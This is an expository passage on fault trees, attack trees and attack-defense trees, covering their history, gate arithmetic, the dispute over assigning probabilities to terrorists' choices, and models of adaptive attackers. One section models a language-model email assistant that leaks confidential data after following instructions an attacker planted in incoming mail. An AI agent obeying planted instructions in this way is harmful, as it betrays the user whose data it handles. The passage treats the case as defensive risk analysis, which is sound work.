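# Can Fault Trees and Attack Trees Describe Adaptive Attackers and Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems?

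## What are fault trees and attack trees, and what do they take for granted?

A fault tree is a diagram that traces an unwanted event, such as an accidental missile launch, down to the component failures that can cause it. Logical gates, mostly AND and OR, connect the failures. An attack tree has the same form, but its root is an attacker's goal and its leaves, the events at the bottom, are steps the attacker can take. Engineers draw fault trees for aircraft, power plants and data centers, and security analysts draw attack trees for voting systems and industrial control systems. Either kind of tree gives the analyst a finite list of events, and if each event has a probability, a short calculation gives the probability of the bad outcome.

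Critics argue that fault trees and attack trees fail in three cases. An attacker may learn and change plans. A machine-learning component may cause harm even though nothing in it has broken. And an agent built on a language model, which carries out tasks over many steps using tools such as email or a browser, may have more possible actions than anyone can list. How valid these criticisms are depends on what the trees are and what calculations on them require.

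### From missiles to safes

According to Ericson (1999), H. Watson and A. Mearns of Bell Telephone Laboratories devised fault trees around 1961 so that the U.S. Air Force could evaluate the launch controls of the Minuteman nuclear missile. Boeing soon adopted the technique. Boeing's 1963 *WS-133B Fault Tree Analysis Program Plan* set out two top events (the unwanted outcomes at the root), an inadvertent launch and a faulty one. It split the first into three branches: something wrongly starts the launch sequence, random failures produce the launch events by themselves, or the two combine. Contractors were to refine each branch to a level where they could readily substantiate a failure probability.

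Fault trees were meant to reveal the weak points of a design before they caused an accident. Boeing's *Fault Tree for Safety*, a later guide for aircraft designers, uses the example of a theoretical airplane losing landing-gear steering during takeoff. A computer analysis of the tree estimated the probability at 0.012 per 100,000 flight hours and identified the dominant paths to this failure, including a jammed metering valve and loose parts near the rudder pedals. With five assumed design changes, the estimate fell to 0.0043.

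NASA avoided quantitative risk analysis until the Challenger accident of 1986 because an early calculation had put the chance of getting Apollo astronauts to the Moon and back unacceptably low, according to Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002), in *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*. The nuclear industry began using probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) sooner, after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. PRA estimates risk by combining the probabilities and consequences of the event sequences that lead to harm. Nuclear analysts often pair fault trees with event trees, which start from an initial event and branch into its possible outcomes, each with a probability. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Federal Aviation Administration now both require fault trees, according to Nicoletti, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues (2023), in *PFL*.

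Security analysts borrowed the form some thirty years after its invention. *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (Kordy, Piètre-Cambacédès and Schweitzer, 2013) traces attack trees from the "threat logic trees" that Weiss published in 1991 to a 1998 paper by Salter and colleagues, which first used the name "attack tree". Most people credit the idea to the security writer Bruce Schneier, who made it popular. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) begins with the example of opening a safe. An attacker can pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or arrange a faulty installation beforehand. One way to learn the combination is to eavesdrop on the owner, which requires that the attacker listen in AND that the owner say the numbers aloud.

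### Gates, cut sets and probabilities

An OR gate's event happens if at least one of the events below it happens, and an AND gate's event happens only if all of them do. Voting gates are also common. A voting gate's event happens if at least *k* of the *n* events below it happen, and analysts can always rewrite the gate with ANDs and ORs.

Ruijters and Stoelinga, in *Fault Tree Analysis*, illustrate the gates with a small computer. It has one bus, one power supply, two processors and three memory units, of which it can spare one. The computer fails if the bus fails, or if both of its processing units fail; a processing unit fails if its own processor fails, or the shared power supply fails, or two memory units fail. (They add the condition that the computer is in use, which makes no difference here.)

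An analyst can read the minimal cut sets off such a tree. A cut set is a combination of leaves that together cause the top event, and it is minimal if no smaller part of it is enough. The computer has six: the bus alone, the power supply alone, the two processors together, and each of the three pairs of memory units. Losing all three memory units also brings the machine down, but that set is not minimal, since two are enough. In symbols, let *f*(*S*) equal 1 if the top event happens when exactly the leaves in *S* happen, and 0 otherwise. A minimal cut set is then a set *C* with *f*(*C*) = 1 and *f*(*C*′) = 0 for every proper subset *C*′. The tree is equivalent to one OR gate over its minimal cut sets, so the list of these sets captures all of the tree's logic. A set with only one or two members usually marks a weak point in the design.

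Probabilities travel from the leaves to the root. If the events below a gate are independent of one another, with probabilities *p*₁ to *pₙ*, the rules are

- AND: *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *pₙ*
- OR: 1 − (1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × … × (1 − *pₙ*)

The probability of an OR gate is one minus the probability that none of its inputs occurs. In an example from Ruijters and Stoelinga, an AND gate combines leaves with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.1 to give 0.012. An OR gate then combines this result with another leaf of probability 0.1, so the root has probability 1 − 0.988 × 0.9 = 0.1108.

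Attack trees can carry other quantities just as easily. Schneier assigns a price to each leaf of his attack tree for a safe. An OR gate takes the price of its cheapest child, and an AND gate takes the sum of its children's prices. The cheapest attack without special equipment is a bribe of $20,000. If the owner raises the pay of the person who knows the combination, and the bribe needed rises to $80,000, the cheapest such attack costs $60,000, presumably the price of hiring thugs to make threats. The defense therefore adds $40,000 to the cost of the cheapest such attack, although the bribe rose by $60,000.

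*Attack Trees vs. Fault Trees* (Budde, Kolb and Stoelinga, 2021) proves that plain fault trees and plain attack trees are the same mathematical object, but practitioners calculate with them differently. A safety engineer wants the total probability that anything goes wrong. A security analyst often assumes that an attacker will choose one promising route rather than try them all, and so takes the maximum at each OR gate to find the probability of the attacker's best single option. For one small tree in the paper, the first method gives 0.455 and the second gives 0.35.

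### Adding defenders and accidents

An attack-defense tree is an attack tree that also contains the defender's countermeasures and the attacker's responses to them. *Attack–Defense Trees* (Kordy, Mauw and colleagues, 2012) introduced the form because plain attack trees cannot represent this interaction. Each node may have children of its own kind (attack or defense), which break it into sub-goals, and one child of the opposite kind, which counters it. In the paper's data center example, passwords protect customers' data, and a dictionary attack defeats simple passwords. Requiring strong passwords defeats the dictionary attack, but it leads employees to write their passwords on sticky notes, which a burglar can find. Attacks and defenses can alternate for as many levels as the analyst can think of.

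An attack-fault tree has both accidental failures and attack steps among its leaves. Kumar and Stoelinga (2017) proposed it in *Quantitative Security and Safety Analysis with Attack-Fault Trees* for systems that have to withstand both, such as power plants and medical devices. In an example from Pekaric, Groner and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems*, a drone hits a person if a rotor is damaged or if its flight path goes out of control. One way to lose control is to lose the radio messages that steer the drone, either through a poor connection or because an attacker identifies the receiving components AND floods them with traffic. The tree describes possible hazards but doesn't represent the system's current state, so Pekaric and colleagues' software generates a new tree when the drone's components or data flows change. *Querying Attack-Fault-Defense Trees*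 (2025) uses trees that also include countermeasures, with case studies from a smart grid and aerospace.

### A tree for an email assistant

Suppose a company gives its staff an email assistant built on a language model. The assistant reads incoming mail, searches company files and sends replies. The top event is that confidential data reaches an outsider.

This can happen through prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads so that it acts against its user's wishes. For the attack to work, someone must send a message containing such instructions, the filter that screens incoming mail must miss it, and the agent must follow the instructions. The agent can also send the data to the wrong person by mistake, with no attacker involved. The numbers below are invented, and each is the probability of an event over one fixed period of use.

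| Leaf | Kind | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions are planted | attack step | 0.3 |
| The agent follows them | failure under attack | 0.1 |
| The filter misses the message | failure under attack | 0.2 |
| The agent sends the data by mistake | accident | 0.002 |

An AND gate joins the first three leaves, and an OR gate joins the result to the fourth. The tree has two minimal cut sets: {instructions planted, agent follows them, filter misses the message} and {agent sends the data by mistake}. The attack branch has probability 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.006. The root has probability 1 − (1 − 0.006) × (1 − 0.002) = 0.007988, or about 0.008. An analyst who took the maximum at the OR gate, following the attack-tree convention, would report 0.006.

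Three quarters of the risk comes from the attack, even though the accident needs only one event. If the company improves the filter until it misses one message in ten, the probability of the attack branch halves to 0.003 and the root probability drops to about 0.005. Removing the accidental mistakes altogether would lower the root probability only to 0.006. If the tree is right, even this toy example shows that the company should spend its money on the filter.

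### Order and repetition

It would be unfair to judge the method by its plainest version. Two extensions are standard, and both are old.

The first is the ordered gate. *Fault Tree for Safety* already has a PRIORITY AND gate, whose output occurs only if its inputs occur in a given order. Boeing's example is an automatic switch that brings in emergency power when the main source fails. Power is lost if the switch breaks before the main source does, but not if it breaks after emergency power is on. Attack trees have a similar sequential AND gate, which requires the attacker to finish one step before starting the next. An intruder who must disable an alarm and then silence a dog needs the sum of the two times, whereas two machine parts that wear out side by side will both have failed after the longer of their two times. Some analysts also model attackers who reorder steps or retry failed ones.

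The second extension is the repeated leaf, a single event that feeds several gates. In Ruijters and Stoelinga's computer example, the power supply is a repeated leaf because it serves both processing units. A diagram with repeated leaves is a directed graph without cycles rather than a tree, and the simple bottom-up rule no longer works on it. Ruijters and Stoelinga give the example of an AND gate whose two inputs are the same event, with probability 0.1. The correct answer is 0.1, but the bottom-up rule gives 0.01. Analysts avoid the error by calculating from the minimal cut sets with a correction for overlap, or by converting the tree into a binary decision diagram, which branches on whether each leaf has happened. They also add repeated leaves deliberately. For example, when a part and its spare come from the same factory, a shared manufacturing defect can be a leaf that feeds both.

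### Five assumptions

With or without these extensions, a root probability such as 0.008 rests on assumptions that the diagram does not display.

1. The leaves can be listed in advance. A route to the top event that nobody drew contributes nothing to the calculation, just as if it were impossible. The literature has never hidden this. Stamatelatos and colleagues warn that a fault tree is "not a model of all possible system failures" and covers only the faults its analyst judges realistic. Schneier concedes that "there's always the chance that you forgot about an attack". Completeness, the property that a tree contains every way in which its top event can come about, is thus a goal of the work and nothing in the method guarantees it. If the assistant can also leak data through, say, a calendar invitation, then 0.008 covers only part of the risk.

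2. Each leaf either happens or does not. For a relay that sticks this is a fair description. It fits less well where a component gets gradually worse, or works as built and performs badly only under some triggering condition such as glare. Engineers have ways to squeeze quantities into the form. To analyze a loss of cabin pressure, Boeing's engineers gave each leak a size, added the sizes up and let the event occur once the total exceeded what the air supply could replace. Ruijters and Stoelinga also describe extensions in which a part has more than two states, for instance a valve that can stick open or stick shut. The email assistant might send a whole file, one sentence of it, or a vague paraphrase, and somebody has to decide where "confidential data reaches an outsider" begins.

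3. Leaf probabilities are fixed, and do not react to the analysis or the defense. The 1963 ground rules for the Minuteman trees state it outright: contractors were to assume that failures occur "in a random manner". Fixed need not mean constant over time. An aircraft engine fails more often at full power than at idle, and Boeing's analysts allowed for that. What matters is that an engine does not fail more often because an engineer has found its weak spot, or because the airline has strengthened another part. People who attack systems may well respond in that way. The better filter halves the attack branch only if the senders of planted instructions go on writing the same messages as before. Budde and colleagues add that the probabilities of basic attack steps are very hard to know in the first place.

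4. Leaves are independent unless the dependence is drawn. Both rules for combining probabilities need it. Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues (2021), in *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis*, note that statistical independence of the leaves holds by assumption in fault trees and attack trees alike. A repeated leaf can express a shared cause, but only one the analyst has noticed. In the email tree a cleverly worded message might both sway the agent and slip past the filter. Multiplying 0.1 by 0.2 would then give too low a figure.

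5. The function is monotone, so that more failures never make things safer. Engineers call such a tree coherent, and any tree built from AND and OR gates has the property: if a set of leaves causes the top event, so does every larger set. Real systems sometimes break the rule. An airplane with two engines swerves if one of them fails, but not if both do, and Boeing had an EXCLUSIVE OR gate for the purpose. If the email assistant loses its connection to the mail server, that is a failure, and no data can leave by email while it lasts. NOT gates can represent such cases, although Ruijters and Stoelinga pass on the older advice that a tree which needs one often contains a modeling error. Between safety and security the conflict can be quite genuine. Kolb and colleagues use a locked door, which keeps burglars out and traps the residents in a fire. If an analyst lists "door locked" and "door unlocked"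 as two independent leaves of a plain tree, the calculation gives some probability to a door that is both.

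## Can a tree give a probability to what an intelligent attacker will choose?

The fullest dispute over giving fixed probabilities to an attacker's choices concerns an event tree that the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) used in 2006 to rank the risks of terrorist attacks with biological agents. The tree gave a probability to every decision the terrorists might make. A committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reviewed the work in *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* (2008) and concluded that event trees alone could not model terrorism. The argument that followed also applies to attack trees, because an analyst who gives a probability to a leaf such as "instructions are planted" is also guessing what somebody will decide.

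### Seventeen stages

The DHS tree followed an attack through 17 stages, including the choice of target, the choice among 28 agents, and detection. According to the National Research Council, 12 of the 17 stages were attackers' choices. The probability of each outcome at a stage could depend on earlier outcomes. DHS multiplied the probabilities along a path to get the probability of one scenario. It combined this with an estimate of the deaths, then added up the results for all scenarios involving an agent to get that agent's risk. The main product was a ranking of the 28 agents.

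DHS took the method from studies of nuclear reactor accidents. Its contractor showed the committee a slide describing the move from reactors to terrorism as "in general straightforward". The slide is in the attachments to DHS (2008), the department's reply to a draft of the review. The committee disagreed. In a reactor study, a branch stands for something like a valve that may stick. In the DHS tree, most branches stood for decisions, but the tree still represented them as chance nodes, decision analysts' term for points where the outcome is random.

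The National Research Council's central objection was that the probability of an attacker's choice should be "an output of analysis, not an input". Terrorists look for weaknesses and adjust their tactics, so what they will do depends on what the defender has done. The committee added that after a first attack all of the assessment's assumptions and parameter values would change. (It also criticized the way DHS scaled its results and the detail of its epidemic models, but those complaints have nothing to do with trees.)

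In *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*, five of the committee's members (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008) imagine the same method applied to the attacks of September 11, 2001. Experts would have given small probabilities to al-Qaeda's choosing the World Trade Center and to its choosing airplanes. Multiplying these by the number of deaths would have given a tiny number, and the risk would have looked insignificant. The argument is weaker than it seems, because any one scenario among thousands should have a small probability, and the risks of all the scenarios add up. The multiplication misleads only if the individual probabilities are wrong, which they may well be if experts rate each choice separately and overlook what the attackers want to achieve.

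### Three ways to let the attacker choose

The committee proposed three replacements for the chance nodes. The simplest turns the event tree into a decision tree by adding decision nodes, where somebody picks the branch that is best for them. The analyst works backward from the end of the tree, averaging over the outcomes at each chance node and taking the best branch at each decision node. In the committee's "Bioterrorist Decision Model", the terrorist maximizes expected damage at every node that represents a terrorist's decision. American actions stay as chance nodes because the terrorist is uncertain about them. Analysts could keep using much of the DHS data and solve the tree with ordinary commercial software.

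The second proposal, defender-attacker-defender optimization, has three moves. The defender chooses a set of defenses *d* within a budget. The attacker sees them and chooses the attack *a* that does the most damage. The defender then limits the harm by a mitigation effort *m*, using only what the earlier investments have put in place. In symbols, the defender looks for

min over *d*, max over *a*, min over *m* of [damage(*d*, *a*) − mitigated(*d*, *a*, *m*)]

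Vaccine is useful at the last step, for example, only if the defender bought it at the first. The model lets the attacker spread effort over several attacks, and the optimization calculates the shares, which serve as probabilities, so no expert has to supply them. The model assumes that the attacker wants to maximize exactly what the defender wants to minimize. The committee defended this assumption as prudent because an attacker with some other aim will do less damage than the model predicts.

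The third proposal comes from game theory. The analyst draws up a table with a row for each defense, a column for each attack and a loss in each cell, then solves for the best choices of both sides. Because the losses are uncertain, in the committee's version the analyst generates many such tables at random and counts how often each decision is the best. This keeps the analyst from overlooking a threat that is nearly as bad as the worst one.

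The committee did not present any of the three as a complete solution, and it recommended exploring them "in addition to using event trees". But it wanted nobody to use the existing assessment for decisions until DHS had corrected it.

### The defense of probabilities

In its reply, DHS denied that it had ignored the terrorists' intelligence. The analysts had discussed the terrorists' aims and decisions and considered the likely consequences before supplying the probabilities. A committee member, Stephen Pollock, had accepted in a meeting that an analyst could combine all this into one number. DHS also criticized both alternatives, the decision tree and the optimization, for assuming that terrorists know which early choices will lead to the most deaths, when the government's own models could not always predict that. A realistic version would need data on how terrorists perceive the consequences,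 which DHS did not have.

Barry Ezell and Detlof von Winterfeldt, two risk analysts, made the philosophical case for assigning probabilities to attackers' choices in a note for DHS. Ezell, Bennett and colleagues repeated it in *Probabilistic risk analysis and terrorism risk* (2010). They argue that all probabilities are conditional on what we currently know. An estimate of what terrorists will do depends on present defenses, motives and capabilities, much as an estimate for a machine depends on its present state. When the defenses change, the analyst assesses the probabilities again. In the note, Ezell and von Winterfeldt acknowledge that absolute probabilities of attack are very hard to judge, but say that comparisons are easier and that event trees break an unmanageably large set of scenarios into parts that experts can think about.

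DHS also polled seven risk experts. Five agreed with Ezell and von Winterfeldt, and the other two wanted additional methods rather than a replacement. But the poll was about event trees in general, and not all of the experts knew the 2006 assessment.

Part of the disagreement is about words. Ezell and von Winterfeldt count decision trees as a kind of probabilistic risk assessment, so the approach they defend includes the committee's first alternative. The rest of the disagreement is practical. If experts supply the attack probabilities, a government choosing among fifty sets of defenses would have to ask them for new ones fifty times, and the 2006 tree needed thousands of probabilities for a single baseline. A model in which the attacker chooses recalculates the attack probabilities for each set of defenses.

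### Rankings that change what they rank

Gerald Brown, who had sat on the committee, and Louis Anthony Cox argued directly against the philosophical case in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011). They begin with an attacker who can read the defender's analysis. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. The attacker avoids the top two, since the defender may be ready for them, and the bottom two, since they may be too hard, and carries out the one in the middle. Whatever order the experts choose, the two attacks they rank as most likely have a probability of zero.

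A different attacker has no idea which attack will work and copies the one that the defender's analysis rates most likely to succeed. The top-ranked attack is then the one chosen, even if the ranking was generated at random. The same ranking can be right for one attacker and wrong for another, because it doesn't include the rule each uses to choose. Earthquakes don't raise this problem, because hazard maps don't affect them.

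Both stories require the ranking to leak. The government had classified the 2006 report as secret, so they apply less to it than to a published list. Secrecy does not fully solve the problem, because large defensive investments are hard to hide and reveal what the defender fears.

Another example does not involve a leak. DHS and Ezell's group calculated risk by multiplying the probability of an attack, the probability that it succeeds if it occurs, and its consequences. Brown and Cox imagine an attacker who waits until the chance of success reaches some level *p*. A more patient attacker sets *p* higher, so the probability of success in the formula depends on the attacker's patience as well as the target's weakness.

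### Two targets

The main example in the paper has two attack plans, A and B. Both sides know that A would succeed with probability 0.3 and B with probability 0.6. A successful attack kills a million people if the defender has not prepared. The defender can prepare heavily for one plan, which cuts its death toll to 100,000, or lightly for both, which cuts the toll of either to 200,000. These preparations don't change either plan's chance of success. The attacker can make only one attempt and cares only about success.

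On these facts the attacker should choose B, and so the defender should guard B. Brown and Cox call this the traditional analysis. Now suppose that the attacker can do some research beforehand that reveals for certain whether B would work. With probability 0.6 the answer is yes, and the attacker carries out B. With probability 0.4 the answer is no, and the attacker falls back on A, which succeeds three times in ten. The expected number of lives saved is

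- guarding only B: 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000
- guarding both lightly: 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000

The defender loses an expected 36,000 lives by preparing for the more likely attack because the attacker learns something between the defender's decision and the attack. This happens even though no information has leaked and the attacker has not reacted to the defense.

How much this matters depends on what the attacker can learn. If research can only move B's chance of success to 0.4 or 0.8, and A's to 0.25 or 0.35, the attacker will choose B whatever the results, so guarding B is right. If the attacker can test both plans fully, and prefers A when both would work, then the probability of attack A is 0.3 and that of attack B is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. In the remaining 28 percent of cases, the attacker does not attack.

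The defender usually does not know which of these attackers they face, so a probability of 0, 0.3 or 0.4 for attack A would fit everything they know. Brown and Cox call such a collection of possible probabilities an uncertainty set. They advise making a robust choice instead of looking for the one correct value, which means picking the defense whose worst expected loss over the whole set is smallest. The table applies this rule under their assumptions, with losses in thousands of expected deaths.

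| Defense | Attacker learns nothing useful | Attacker can test B | Attacker can test both | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard A heavily | 600 | 612 | 450 | 612 |
| Guard B heavily | 60 | 180 | 342 | 342 |
| Guard both lightly | 120 | 144 | 144 | 144 |

Guarding both is the robust choice, but it doubles the expected deaths, from 60,000 to 120,000, if the attacker knows no more than the defender. A defender with good reason to believe this should not guard both.

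The table also weakens Brown and Cox's claim that the defender's risk is lowest when the attacker can research both plans, because the attacker will then sometimes give up. A fully informed attacker does make fewer attempts, but succeeds with probability 0.3 + 0.42 = 0.72, against 0.6 for an ignorant one. Even with the best defense, the expected deaths rise from 60,000 to 144,000.

### Knowledge the analyst lacks

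Past data can mislead a defender for a similar reason. In another invented example, attacks of type A have succeeded 505 times in 1,100 and those of type B only 110 times in 1,011. Type A looks like the thing to defend against. But some of the attackers were elite and some ordinary, which the defender does not know:

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 | 10 of 11 |
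| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 | 100 of 1,000 |

Each group of attackers succeeds more often with B. A looks more dangerous in the totals only because the elite attackers mostly used it. If stronger defenses against A push everyone toward B, each group's success rate roughly doubles.

Ezell and Collins (2011) replied in a one-page *Letter to the Editor*. Brown and Cox quote them as calling it an "obvious fact" that intelligence analysts consider what terrorists know when they assess the probability of an attack. They also objected that toy examples do not prove that the proposed methods would work at full scale, and defended expert prediction by citing a Pentagon crisis-warning system whose standards were 80 percent accuracy and 70 percent precision.

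Brown and Cox's *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011) replies that an analyst cannot take account of knowledge that only the attacker has, as the table of elite and ordinary attackers shows. The table is a toy example, but that is enough to refute a general claim. On the warning system, they quote an evaluation that found naive models could nearly reach those standards, largely by assuming that whatever was happening would continue. A model that assumes this misses the start and end of every conflict.

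They are right that a small counterexample disproves the claim that conditioning works the same way for terrorists as for machines. But it does not show how often the error is large, so Ezell's complaint about scale remains unanswered on that point. The argument from hidden knowledge applies to decision trees as well as event trees, because an analyst who does not know what the attacker knows cannot fill in the attacker's side of a decision tree. Robust choice requires less information, but somebody still has to list what the attacker might have learned.

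### The methods side by side

*A Comparative Analysis of PRA and Intelligent Adversary Methods* (Merrick and Parnell, 2011) applied the rival methods to one problem, screening shipping containers for radiological material. The methods were event trees, influence diagrams (a compact way of drawing a decision problem), Bayesian networks, decision trees, game theory and combinations of these. Estimating the probability of each attacker decision directly was a complex judgment, mainly because the attacker adapts to what the defender does. Methods that model the attacker's own decision broke this judgment into smaller ones and made explicit how the risk shifted when the defense changed. Parnell had chaired the 2008 committee, so the comparison is not neutral. Its conclusion is more moderate than the committee's, since it treats both ways of representing an attacker as options open to the analyst.

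Adversarial risk analysis, one of the methods that Merrick and Parnell favor, combines ideas from both camps. In *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, Rios and Rios Insua object to standard game theory because it assumes common knowledge, meaning that each side knows the other's aims and beliefs, or at least that both sides agree on the probabilities of the various possibilities. Terrorists and governments conceal this information. Rios and Rios Insua therefore advise only the defender. They keep a probability for each attack, as Ezell and colleagues would want, but calculate it from a model of the attacker's decision.

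Suppose the defender must decide whether to put undercover marshals on airplanes, and the attacker must decide whether to attempt a hijacking without knowing which she has chosen. In the numbers that Rios and Rios Insua give, a hijacking succeeds with probability 0.1 if there are marshals and 0.8 if there are none. On a scale from 0 to 100 the defender values the outcomes as follows:

| | No successful hijacking | Successful hijacking |
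|---|---|---|
| Marshals | 80 | 0 |
| No marshals | 100 | 10 |

If *q* is the probability that the attacker tries, using the marshals is worth 80 − 8*q* to the defender and doing without them is worth 100 − 72*q*. The marshals are the better choice when *q* exceeds 0.3125.

To find it, the defender writes down the problem as the attacker would see it. For each action *a* the attacker's expected gain is

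Σ over *d* of π(*d*) × [Σ over *s* of *u*(*a*, *s*) × *p*(*s* | *d*, *a*)]

where π(*d*) is the attacker's belief that the defender has chosen *d*, *u* is the value the attacker puts on success or failure *s*, and *p* is the attacker's estimate of the chance of each. The defender knows none of these exactly, so she gives each a range of possible values, draws a set at random, notes which action is best for the attacker, and repeats. The share of draws in which hijacking comes out best is *q*. In the example she also allows for two classes of attacker, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2.

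The belief π(*d*) is hard to model because the attacker forms it by thinking about the defender, who is thinking about the attacker. Rios and Rios Insua model as many of these layers as the defender has information for, then use a noninformative distribution for the next one and test whether the answer is sensitive to it. This is an honest way to end the recursion, but the final probability may depend partly on a layer about which nobody knows anything.

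### Fixed numbers or the tree itself?

An analyst can write the resulting *q* on a chance node. The 2008 committee's complaint applies to probabilities that experts supply once and that stay the same when the defense changes, not to probabilities calculated from a model of the attacker for each defense.

Brown and Cox's two-target example also supports event trees more than its conclusion suggests. An event tree with a probability of 0.6 on a successful attack B and 0.4 on a switch to A gives the correct answer, 576,000. A decision node gives the wrong answer if the analyst leaves out the research, because the simulated attacker then picks B every time. The tree needs a chance node for the result of the research, placed before the attacker's decision. Brown and Cox accept that decision trees and game trees can represent this. A tree can also represent the self-defeating ranking if it treats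 publication as a move by the defender that the attacker sees before choosing.

An analyst can draw the marshals and the hijackers as a tree, but cannot solve it by working backward if neither side sees the other's move, because each side's best choice depends on the other's. The solution has to come from an equilibrium calculation or from nested guesses like those of Rios and Rios Insua.

Fault trees and plain attack trees are more exposed to this problem than event trees, because AND and OR gates cannot represent a choice that follows a discovery. If A and B are two leaves under an OR gate, the attack-tree convention of taking the maximum gives 0.6, the success rate of an attacker who picks the better plan without testing either. The safety engineer's rule gives 1 − 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.72, which equals the success rate of an attacker who can test B first. The diagram is the same in both cases,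 so it doesn't show which attacker the analyst had in mind.

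## How much adaptation can an attack tree represent?

The same attack tree can model a clumsy attacker or one who reacts to every result. Researchers in Estonia, including Ahto Buldas, Aivo Jürgenson and Jan Willemson, kept the AND and OR gates but changed the rules for what the attacker can do, mostly to allow more freedom. *Reliable and Efficient Determination of the Likelihood of Rational Attacks* (Lenin, 2015) describes their models in order and adds one.

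In all these models, the attacker earns money for reaching the root, pays for each step, and attacks only if the expected profit is positive. An organization counts as secure if no attack on it has a positive expected profit. Whether it counts as secure therefore depends on how good a strategy the analyst allows the attacker to use.

### One tree, several attackers

Suppose an intruder needs both a stolen password and a copied badge, and can get them in either order. The attack tree is a single AND gate with two leaves. In this invented example, the password costs 10 to attempt and the badge costs 20, each attempt succeeds with probability 0.5, there are no penalties, and the prize is 100.

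In the parallel model the attacker chooses a set of steps and launches them all at once. The expected profit is the probability of reaching the root times the prize, minus the total cost of the steps. Here that is 0.25 × 100 − 30 = −5. The attacker stays away, and the analyst reports that the organization is secure.

Real intruders would try one step and see what happened before trying the next. In Jürgenson and Willemson's *Serial Model for Attack Tree Computations*, the attacker tries steps in an order fixed beforehand, skips any that can no longer affect the outcome, and stops once the outcome is settled. In their example, a thief who wants a company's encrypted secrets needs both the file and its password. Bribing the system administrator or stealing a backup yields the file, while getting the password requires both breaking into the system and installing a keylogger. A thief who has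 bribed the administrator can skip the backup, and one who fails to break in can stop. Jürgenson and Willemson prove that this attacker never does worse than one who launches the same steps all at once, and does strictly better if every step costs something, because the chance of success is the same but the attacker doesn't pay for useless attempts.

In the password example, the intruder tries the password first and tries the badge only if the password works. The expected cost falls from 30 to 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20, and the expected profit rises from −5 to +5. The order matters because starting with the badge gives an expected profit of 0.

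Jürgenson and Willemson wanted to let the attacker choose each next step freely, but found this "too complicated to analyse with the current methods". Buldas and Stepanenko later defined such a fully adaptive attacker by a recurrence, a formula that works out the value of a position from the positions that can follow it:

U(A) = max over *j* of { 0, −Cⱼ − (1 − pⱼ − qⱼ) × Πⱼ + pⱼ × U(A with xⱼ = 1) + qⱼ × U(A with xⱼ = 0) }

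U(A) is the attacker's maximum expected gain from position A, in which some steps may already have succeeded or failed. The 0 stands for giving up. Otherwise the attacker picks an untried step *j* and incurs its cost Cⱼ. With probability pⱼ the step succeeds, and play continues with that leaf set to true. With probability qⱼ it fails unnoticed, and play continues with the leaf set to false. With probability 1 − pⱼ − qⱼ the defender catches the attacker, who incurs a penalty Πⱼ, and the attack ends. U equals the prize once the attacker has reached the root, and 0 once the root can no longer be reached.

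For the intruder, *q* is 0.5 and there is no chance of being caught. Once the intruder has the password, trying for the badge is worth −20 + 0.5 × 100 = 30. Once the intruder has the badge, trying for the password is worth −10 + 0.5 × 100 = 40. At the start, trying for the password is therefore worth −10 + 0.5 × 30 = 5, trying for the badge is worth −20 + 0.5 × 40 = 0, and giving up is worth 0. The best expected value is 5, the same as for the best fixed order, because when both steps are required, the only useful reaction to a failure is to stop.

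A voting gate shows how much an intruder can gain by choosing each step after seeing the result of the last. Suppose the intruder needs any two of three steps, each costing 10, with success probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2 and the same prize of 100. The intruder tries the 0.5 step first. If it succeeds, only one more success is needed, so the 0.8 step comes next. If it fails, both remaining steps must succeed, and the intruder should try the 0.2 step first because it is more likely to fail, in which case there is no need to pay for the other. This plan has an expected profit of 28, while no fixed order yields more than 25.

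The models so far allow one attempt per step. In the infinite repetition model, also by Buldas and Stepanenko, the attacker may repeat a failed step without limit. A failure changes nothing except the money spent, so a step that was the best move before it failed is still the best move. The attacker repeats it until it works, which on average takes 1/p attempts and costs C/p. The password costs 20 on average and the badge 40. Success is certain, and the expected profit is 100 − 60 = +40.

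| What the intruder may do | Expected profit, prize of 100 | Attacking pays if the prize exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Launch both steps at once | −5 | 120 |
| Try the badge, then the password | 0 | 100 |
| Try the password, then the badge | +5 | 80 |
| Same, with two attempts at each step | +18.75 | about 67 |
| Same, with unlimited attempts | +40 | 60 |

The tree, the costs and the probabilities are the same in every row. If the prize is between 60 and 120, the analyst's verdict depends on an assumption about the attacker that the diagram does not show.

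### What realism costs

The more realistic models are hard to compute. Finding the best parallel attack requires comparing sets of steps, including redundant ones, because trying two alternatives together may be worth the extra expense. According to Lenin, the exact method was practical only up to about 30 leaves. In the serial model, Jürgenson and Willemson's algorithm evaluates a given order in time at most quadratic in the number of leaves, but 20 leaves have more than two quintillion orders. The fully adaptive recurrence has to cover combinations of untried, successful and failed leaves, and 20 leaves can have about 3.5 billion of these.

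Jürgenson and Willemson also wrote a genetic algorithm for the parallel model that finds a good attack plan, though not necessarily the best one. It recombines and mutates a population of plans and keeps the most profitable ones, and it handled trees of more than 100 leaves. *Optimal Adversary Behavior for the Serial Model of Financial Attack Trees* (Niitsoo, 2010) gives a linear-time algorithm that works under certain assumptions about the attack.

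Lenin objects to approximations like the genetic algorithm because they can miss the attacker's best plan and underestimate the attacker's profit. The analyst may then call an organization secure when a profitable attack exists. A method that overestimates the profit can only make the opposite mistake, calling a secure organization insecure. Lenin compares this to the practice of civil engineers, who do not need the exact load at which a structure would break if they have a simple and reliable way to show that it will hold. Buldas, Stepanenko and Lenin therefore turned to upper bounds on the attacker's profit. If even the upper bound is not positive, no attack in the tree is profitable.

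For the fully adaptive model they proved two rules that let the analyst work from the leaves to the root:

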